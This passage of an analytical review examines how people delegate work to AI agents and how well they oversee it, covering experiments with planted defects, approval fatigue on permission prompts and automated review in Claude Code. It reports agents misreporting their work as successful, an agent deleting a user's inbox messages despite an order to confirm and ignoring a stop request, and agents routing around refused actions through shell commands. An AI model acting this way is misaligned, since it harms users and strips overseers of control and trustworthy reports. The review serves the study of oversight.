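None of these experiments tests whether the same people remain heavy or light delegators over weeks or months. The aviators finished within two hours, the longest chess game took less than 24 minutes, and the video experiment took about 15 minutes. One student completed three sessions of the video experiment, but Chiatti and colleagues analyzed only the first to avoid overweighting that student.

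Stability could mean that people keep delegating the same amount, or that they keep their order relative to one another. Nargund and colleagues cite longitudinal research in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. This shows that the average can change, but not whether the order of individuals does. If two hypothetical administrators, Ana and Ben, delegate 60% and 20% of their work this year and 80% and 40% next year, both have increased their delegation by 20 percentage points, but Ana still delegates 40 points more than Ben.

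A second session with the same agent would show whether the gap lasts, but not why. Ana might keep delegating more because she trusts machines in general or because she has had good results with this particular agent. Giving both administrators an unfamiliar agent would help separate these explanations. If Ana's heavy use comes from her disposition, she should delegate more than Ben from the first day. If it comes from good experiences with the old agent, much of the gap should disappear, although the experiment with three tasks suggests that some of her confidence would carry over.

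## Whether people find faults in work an agent has finished

The website experiment recorded how often people used the assistant, but not how carefully they checked what it had done. Someone who worries about deletions might delegate them as freely as reads and then check each one twice, a possibility that Dizon and colleagues raise. If most people did this, it would matter much less that they delegate risky and safe actions at similar rates. But the extra checking would prevent harm only if it found the faults.

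*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) separates three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as reading code or running a test. Effective oversight means finding and correcting the fault. For example, an administrator might ask an agent to delete the old Bob Martin test account. She may feel sure that it picked the right one (perceived) and open the user list afterward (behavioral), but her oversight is not effective if she fails to notice that the new manager's account is gone.

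### How developers say they check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents, and identified four kinds of oversight work. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to the user directory.

| Kind of oversight | Example from the interviews | With user accounts |
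|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Listing things the agent may never delete | Barring the agent from deleting accounts |
| Joint planning | Drafting a plan with the agent and splitting a large job into small parts | Agreeing on which accounts to delete |
| Live monitoring | Reading the agent's log as it works and stopping it if it goes wrong | Watching which account it opens |
| Later review | Comparing the new code with the old and running tests | Looking through the user list afterward |

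Researchers studying delegation can easily overlook limits that users set in advance. For example, an administrator might respond to risk by barring the agent from deleting anything, but she does this once, in the settings. Anyone reading her later records would see only that she deletes accounts by hand.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they talked most about reviewing its work afterward. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which often took less than a minute.

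Some developers reviewed important code more strictly. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. We would expect this if people manage risk by checking.

However, the developers also took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, skimmed its summaries, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When they knew little about a subject, some simply trusted the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit".

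Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, so the four kinds of oversight partly reflect those questions. Most importantly, interviews cannot show how many faults the developers missed.

Records of real use don't give a detection rate either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Faults that developers didn't notice weren't counted, because they led to no objection. In about 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by wrongly claiming success, so an agent's own summary is a poor basis for review.

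### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in a coding agent's work so that they could count the ones people missed. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with the agent, which wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could then read, edit and try out the code, and question the agent. Before they handed in their work, it had to pass automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

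| Version of the task | Agent's first attempt | Automatic checks | How a participant could find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | Correct | Passed | There was none |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Passed | By reading the code closely or testing the right case |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Failed | From a comment that came with the failed checks |

In one task, the agent had to work out how much each member owed. The silent defect was that its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

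Participants completed two rounds, doing one task of each version per round. The order of the versions varied between people, but each person had the same order in both rounds. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had turned out.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The feedback probably helped. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, began to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly. The first-round figure therefore probably better reflects how people check when they have no reason to be suspicious.

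Neither figure is a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes, because the results depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

Participants were usually confident even when they handed in faulty code. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones, so confidence was almost no guide to whether a defect remained.

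Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people resolved one of their two silent defects but not the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterward, so finding a fault may have made them feel more thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time presumably went into fixing the code.

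### Where the checks went wrong

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants who failed had tried to check the work beyond running the required checks. The following table shows how far their checking went.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
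| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Behavioral oversight occurred in 92% of these tasks and effective oversight in 39%. In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task's requirements. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the second round, people were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks produced evidence of the defect more often (in 57% of tasks, compared with 42% in the first round).

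People can miss faults even when they know where to look. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions written by a language model were correct. An assertion is a short statement in code about what a function's result should be like. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. They did better than chance overall, but they accepted about half of the incorrect assertions even though judging them was their only task.

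Plain-language explanations did not help the programmers. An explanation that left out part of the statement made them more confident than no explanation did.

Experts outside programming miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors and 29% of two-point errors.

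A large error in a score is not necessarily a harmful one, and the most harmful mistakes may not be the easiest to notice. When Mittal and colleagues asked regular users of agents to rate 23 kinds of failure, the users generally expected the kinds they considered more severe to be less noticeable (ρ = −0.61). For example, flattery is visible in an agent's reply, but the reply may show no sign that the agent bypassed a security control. The study covered only users' expectations, not whether they would have noticed the failures.

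### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake can make people more careful. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment suggests that this effect may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people.

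Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that a visible failure prompts closer checking, but that the effect may fade quickly. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in the same round, participants resolved 38.9%. If the effect had simply faded, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Perhaps a success just after a failure is especially reassuring, but it is at least as likely that these six people were unlucky or less skilled. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but six people are too few to show which explanation is right.

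Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure (38.9% against 40%). This comparison is not very informative either, because half of the "before" cases came from the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. The 40% also doesn't quite match the counts, since 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, or 37%.

### Readiness to delegate and ability to oversee

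Better programmers resolved more silent defects. The resolution rate was 16.7% for the six beginners, 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. People who often delegated multi-step tasks were neither more thorough nor more successful than those who rarely did.

Both results are tentative. The beginners' figure amounts to about two resolved defects in 12 tasks, and the link with skill only just reached significance (p = .041). With 36 participants, a similar link with agent experience could easily have been missed. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence in a larger sample that programming experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy. However, their participants judged a single statement, while those in the other experiment had to work out which case to test, a task that may depend more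 on skill.

There is no good reason to assume that people who delegate a lot are good at checking the results, since a person can be ready to delegate without being able to oversee the work, or the reverse. Using agents often may teach people which requests tend to succeed without teaching them to find a defect in code that runs.

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, by 0.48 points out of 5. But people can only report failures they noticed, so this does not show that experience makes anyone better at noticing them.

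The number of faults users miss depends on both their programming skill and how much they delegate. Suppose four users each have 100 tasks, and the agent makes a silent mistake in 10% of those they delegate. The table applies the detection rates for advanced programmers and beginners to heavy users, who delegate 90 tasks, and light users, who delegate 10.

| User | Faulty results | Share caught | Faults left |
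|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user, advanced | 9 | 57% | 3.9 |
| Heavy user, beginner | 9 | 17% | 7.5 |
| Light user, advanced | 1 | 57% | 0.4 |
| Light user, beginner | 1 | 17% | 0.8 |

The advanced heavy user is much better at checking than the light-using beginner but still lets through almost five times as many of the agent's mistakes. The calculation ignores the mistakes people make when they do the work themselves, so it doesn't show that she should delegate less. The beginner who delegates heavily is in the worst position. An agent can produce code that she could neither write nor properly assess, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

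### Checking more when the stakes are high

Several people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they check more when a task matters. One said they would not directly use an AI's output for high-priority work. Another, a participant in the experiment, said they would have checked more in "a high-stakes task" but felt that these tasks did not deserve the effort. The developers who reviewed production code more strictly than prototypes gave similar accounts. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* also most wanted to approve the one action they could not undo, sending an email, though wanting to approve an email does not mean they would read it carefully.

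These accounts are plausible, but the experiment could not test them because it varied whether the code had a defect and whether the defect was visible, while the consequences of a mistake stayed the same. If many participants found the tasks unimportant, people may catch more defects in serious work. But participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked, and they knew that the automatic checks were incomplete. Both may have made them more careful than usual.

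Even if people check more when the stakes are higher, they may not find more faults. Participants had already done some extra checking in 37 of the 43 tasks they failed. Running the supplied example again would not have helped them, because they needed to think of the case it left out.

Research on AI advice gives little reason to expect higher stakes to solve this problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people with and without AI advice, and with and without something at stake. The stakes did not significantly change the effect of the advice on accuracy (p = .576) or on people's willingness to withhold judgment (p = .312), but they changed its effect on confidence (p = .006). In Johnson's experiment with invented diseases, people followed wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher. Checking an agent's finished work may be different,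 and researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with planted defects and varying how much participants lose if they hand in faulty code.

### A clearer display

Another approach is to make the agent's mistakes easier to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and keeps a long record of its steps, with screenshots.

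In the first study, participants used the agent with its existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The result was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, however, so the tasks may account for some or all of this difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

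For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Effect size |
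|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants recognized wrong answers faster with the new display, although the interval is also consistent with no effect. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but were more confident in doing so with the new one. Accuracy differed by two judgments out of 48, and the published figures imply that both concerned correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display.

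This confidence may have come partly from the check marks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check mark. A user who relied on the mark was therefore trusting the agent's report in a more convincing form. In the study by He and colleagues, plans that looked sound posed a similar problem, and supervising the agent's execution did not improve people's judgment either.

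Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that participants could search the web themselves, and that many redid the task. This may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several participants said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. A quicker way to check could then help them more than it did in the study. But misplaced confidence could also do more harm, because they would be less likely to redo the work and discover the mistake.

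## Whether people read the actions they are asked to approve

A permission prompt can prevent a mistake only if the user reads it, and someone who answers dozens of prompts a day may stop reading them. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission many times in one session.

### Prompts, standing rules and automatic approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, does much of its work by running commands on the user's computer. A command is a line of text that can do anything from running a test to deleting a folder. A typical approval prompt, shown in Anthropic's documentation, contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about such commands, approve it and switch to automated review, or refuse. Two of the three ways to approve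 therefore also reduce the number of later prompts.

"Don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, a standing permission for every command that matches a pattern. The table shows who decides under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a command runs |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user, at each prompt |
| Allow-rule | The user, once, for all matching commands |
| Bypass mode | Nobody, unless the user has set a rule that forbids the command |
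| Auto mode | A language model that checks the command first |

An allow-rule can be a sensible response to risk, as when a programmer lets the agent run tests freely but has it ask about everything else. But many people write much broader rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Only 5% allowed every command outright, but another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. This is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

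Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a user could read the whole prompt and still not know what she was approving.

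### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If they do, someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API appeared to be irreversible. This is only a rough guide to how rare dangerous actions are, because Claude made the classifications and not all the agents were coding agents. The following example assumes that 8 of 1,000 prompts contain a dangerous command and considers three hypothetical users.

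| User | Prompts approved | Dangerous commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses 8 dangerous and 22 unwanted commands | 97% | 8 of 8 |
| Refuses 30 commands at random | 97% | 0.24 of 8, on average |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 8 |

The careful user and the random one have the same approval rate.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in its earlier post on auto mode, so refusals have since fallen from 7% to 3%. People may have become more tired of prompts, or the agent may have proposed fewer unwanted commands. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because commands covered by an allow-rule no longer trigger a prompt and sessions in bypass mode trigger hardly any.

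Planting known errors tests attention more directly. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with code, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends the method.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic ran a large experiment of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

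Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. When the researchers tried auto mode on the same commands, it blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures on how often testers caught a command that auto mode missed, and vice versa.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers clicking through prompts refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands in this experiment, hardly more than auto mode alone.

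Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates compare different people, and Anthropic does not say how the researchers chose when to show it. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the mix of testers may also have changed. If those who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would make up more of the later group, which could account for part of the decline.

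The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Like the students who deleted invented accounts in the website experiment, they had little to lose, and they may have assumed a bad command could do no harm. A programmer protecting her own work might refuse more often. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

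Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it has a commercial interest in showing that users can safely do without interruptions. Its account of the experiment omits how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3% of everything, as ordinary users do, a 5% refusal rate late in a session would be barely better than refusing at random. The rate at which working programmers refuse dangerous commands is uncertain, but it would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for prompts to stop most of them.

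### Automated review becomes the default

Auto mode lets some actions through without a check, such as reading files and editing those inside the project. For most others, a language model uses the user's messages and the agent's commands to judge whether the user authorized the action. This model does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. It should block the agent if, for example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, an error like the mix-up between the two Bob Martins.

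The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. Anthropic wrote that the check was arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully, and that it should not replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

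Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

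On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, and companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. Manual prompts return if auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

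How often people approve actions themselves depends partly on the default setting. Someone who never changes the settings would have approved many commands by hand in July and very few in September, even with the same tasks and attitude to risk. Approval rates from before and after August are also hard to compare, because many people who still approve by hand have chosen to.

### Whether experienced users changed or different users stayed

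Manual approval was still the default in Claude Code when Anthropic published its usage study in February. The study compared users by how many sessions they had completed.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. In the comparison of automatic approval, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the comparison of interruptions, newer users had completed around 10 sessions.

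Anthropic suggests that as users gradually come to trust the agent, they stop approving every step and instead let it work, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and part of the change would be automatic, because users who no longer get prompts can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead.

However, the experienced group contains only people who kept using the product. The approval data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study was published on February 18, 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in those five months means averaging about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much probably differed from the average newcomer from the start.

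For example, suppose that 20 of 100 newcomers always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 15 of the users who always use it and 20 of those who never do complete 750 sessions, then 15 of the 35 remaining users, or 43%, use automatic approval. The rate has more than doubled without anyone changing their behavior. Comparing the same accounts early and late would show how much of the observed increase came from users leaving.

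For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

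It is also unclear how much oversight the interruptions provide. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. These are good reasons to interrupt, but few of them suggest that the user had noticed a dangerous action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more guidance, and the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt more.

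### What developers say about their own attention

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Most said they were more careful with riskier requests: 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files.

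These answers are much more reassuring than the results of the tester experiment. The gap does not prove that the survey respondents misjudged themselves, because the two groups differed and a person can read a command carefully without recognizing the danger. But it fits the earlier suspicion that risk affects people's answers more than their behavior.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these, 21% said they often or very often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files this way, and 36% said the same of requests to use the internet or other external services. Developers reported being moderately more careful with some actions than with others.

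Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not always review its actions closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Even an excellent code reviewer could miss an action such as sending a file to another company, because it may leave no trace in the code.

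Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Wu and colleagues suspected this was because heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the association remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

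Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. This association was statistically significant in 48 of 77 pairings of a kind of work with a type of action. The survey found no sign that people who delegate heavily make up for it by reading prompts more carefully. If administrators behave the same way, someone like Ana, who delegates 45 of her 50 deletions, may also be the least likely to check which accounts the agent is about to delete.

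### Confirmation and the feeling of control

A confirmation prompt might at least make people feel more in control. Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Balancing automation and control*. They asked employed adults in Germany to request a fictional business trip from Hamburg to Munich through a chatbot. For 233 people, the chatbot submitted the request as soon as it had enough information. For another 229, it first showed the details and waited for confirmation. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot, their sense of autonomy, and the chatbot's transparency, ease of use and usefulness.

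Asking for confirmation made little difference to how people felt about this fairly harmless task. The two groups differed slightly when the researchers analyzed all five ratings together (p = .047), but no single rating differed significantly. Even a model that also included age and gender explained only 3.5% of the variance. With more than 200 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a large effect on autonomy or trust.

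Hennekeuser and colleagues measured participants' opinions but did not record whether participants read the trip details before confirming them, or whether they would have noticed the wrong city. The same experiment could have measured both if the chatbot had sometimes entered Münster instead of Munich.

Feeling in control is also a poor sign of how well people are protected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Participants reported similarly high control with all three versions of the permission system, but those using one version let through noticeably more actions that went beyond the assigned task.

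### Person, task and form of request

The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for the idea that delegation depends on personal tendency. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, while average differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%.

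The remaining 70.3% could include much sensitivity to the task, since opposite responses from different developers would again cancel out in the averages. Some people may also prefer the high end of a rating scale, which would add to the differences between developers. As Wu and colleagues point out, many agents set permissions for a whole session or project instead of for each kind of work. This makes people look consistent even if they would like to treat tasks differently.

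Yan's experiment shows more directly that the action matters. Of the 18 actions in the simulated day, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. In one version, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused about 6% of the necessary actions and 60% of the unnecessary ones, so they were clearly paying attention to the requests. Approval of the unnecessary actions also varied greatly.

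| Action beyond the assigned task | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

The same 34 people judged all seven actions, so differences between people cannot explain these gaps. Reversibility alone does not explain them either. People approved permanently deleting an old timesheet as often as they approved the insurance, perhaps because the timesheet seemed worthless.

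These participants did much better than the testers who saw a dangerous command. They answered only 18 prompts, which were written in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved, and supervising the agent was their only task. The testers read commands while trying to get coding work done. The two experiments also differed in their participants and in what counted as a bad action, so comparing them cannot show how much the small number of prompts, the plain language and the single task each helped.

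Another part of Yan's experiment suggests that the permission system itself affects decisions. A different group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. Overall, the share of these actions that they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. The reason is unclear, but people who had just written rules may have felt that they had already taken care of safety.

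In Claude Code's records, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, the largest contrast in the data. A plan describes the intended work in words, whereas a prompt may show only a line of code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, and the single-command prompts that dominate current products give them the least. A plan also comes before the work starts, when changing course takes little effort.

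Users may reject plans more often than single commands without reading them more closely, though, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it over one of them. If she had a 3% chance of objecting to any single command or plan step, she would reject about 39% of plans with 16 independent steps (1 − 0.97^16). Users who reject many plans may also reject the wrong ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could not edit the plans trusted flawed ones as often as sound ones.

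It is much harder to believe that differences between users explain the whole gap. Each person would have to reject plans and commands at the same rate, and the plans would have to go mostly to critical users. In the simplest case, users who reject 39% of everything would receive all the plans but less than 8% of the permission prompts, and everyone else would approve every command, which would be very odd behavior. Critical users could still account for some of the gap, because Anthropic's published figures do not show whether the same people answered both kinds of request.

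## Where safeguards belong when users differ

Developers usually have to build one product for people who delegate a lot and people who delegate little. Dizon and colleagues advise developers to build confirmation steps, previews of pending changes and reversible operations into the agent's path, rather than count on users to avoid risky delegation. They recommend that these safeguards be at least as strong as those in the graphical interface.

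### An argument that needs little evidence

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent will sometimes take a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong account.
2. Designers cannot assume that users will keep the riskiest actions for themselves.
3. A safeguard on the agent's path can protect users whether or not they hold back.
4. This protection is worth the extra effort it costs them.
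5. Developers should therefore build safeguards into the agent's path.

Dizon and colleagues state only the second step and the conclusion, but their argument also depends on the other steps. The second step requires only that nobody has shown that users reliably hold back, not that delegation depends on personality or that users ignore risk. The website experiment's inconclusive result therefore doesn't undermine it. A designer who wrongly expects users to be careful also leaves them unprotected, which is much worse than adding some unnecessary clicks for users who turn out to be careful.

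Even with good evidence that users limit what they delegate, safeguards would still be needed, because the agent could pick the wrong account in one of the few deletions that a careful administrator delegates.

The third and fourth steps are less well supported. Dizon and colleagues did not test any of the interface patterns they discuss, so their experiment does not show that these patterns would prevent harm or that users would tolerate them.

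A safeguard that is "at least as strong" should also do more than require the same number of clicks. When an agent picks the account, a dialog with the same wording protects an administrator less, because she may never have opened the record. The agent's confirmation prompt could therefore show both Bob Martins, with their addresses and groups, and mark the one the agent is about to delete.

A safeguard also has to be built into the software, because an agent may not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In 56 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent had failed to follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because a long session had pushed the instruction out of the model's context window.

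Blocking a single function may not be enough either. In 77 of the reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the shell commands that could do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way after a user refuses a request. They suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

Some of Dizon and colleagues' other advice conflicts slightly with their advice on safeguards. They want developers to make each handoff quick and to judge hybrid interfaces by how much effort they save, measured in clicks, for example. But a confirmation adds a click, so a company that measured only effort would have a reason to remove it. The company would also need to measure how many harmful actions the confirmation stops.

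### Whether delegation should be the default

Dizon and colleagues also advise against making delegation the default. Telling participants to use the assistant as much as possible raised average use only modestly. The researchers reason that if an explicit instruction cannot produce uniform adoption, a default will not either.

People who ignore an instruction may still go along with a default, because they have to remember an instruction and act on it in every task, whereas a default takes effect when they do nothing. For example, if clicking on a user's name opened a chat with the agent and the old form was two menus away, someone who had ignored an instruction to use the chat might well use it.

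Defaults have a substantial effect in many other settings. A meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, described by Columbia Business School, found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. The results varied, and two studies found the opposite effect, so a default might still fail for agents. Comparing the same Claude Code users before and after its default changed in August would provide better evidence, at least about approving actions.

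Uniform adoption is also the wrong test, because a default could double the average amount of delegation and still leave large differences between people. A default that had no effect would do little harm beyond annoying people who prefer forms. A better reason to avoid one is that it might lead people to delegate deletions they would otherwise have done by hand, regardless of how well they check the agent. The advice may therefore be right even though the reasoning behind it is weak.

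### Two users and two levels of checking

A simple calculation shows how personal differences and safeguards combine:

harmful actions that run = risky tasks × share delegated × agent's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a light user and a heavy user each face 1,000 risky tasks. The light user delegates 20% of them and the heavy user 80%, and the agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of the tasks it gets. The table's two levels of checking come from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%.

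| User | Tasks delegated | Harmful mistakes | Still run if the check catches 13.6% | Still run if the check catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 200 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Heavy | 800 | 8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |

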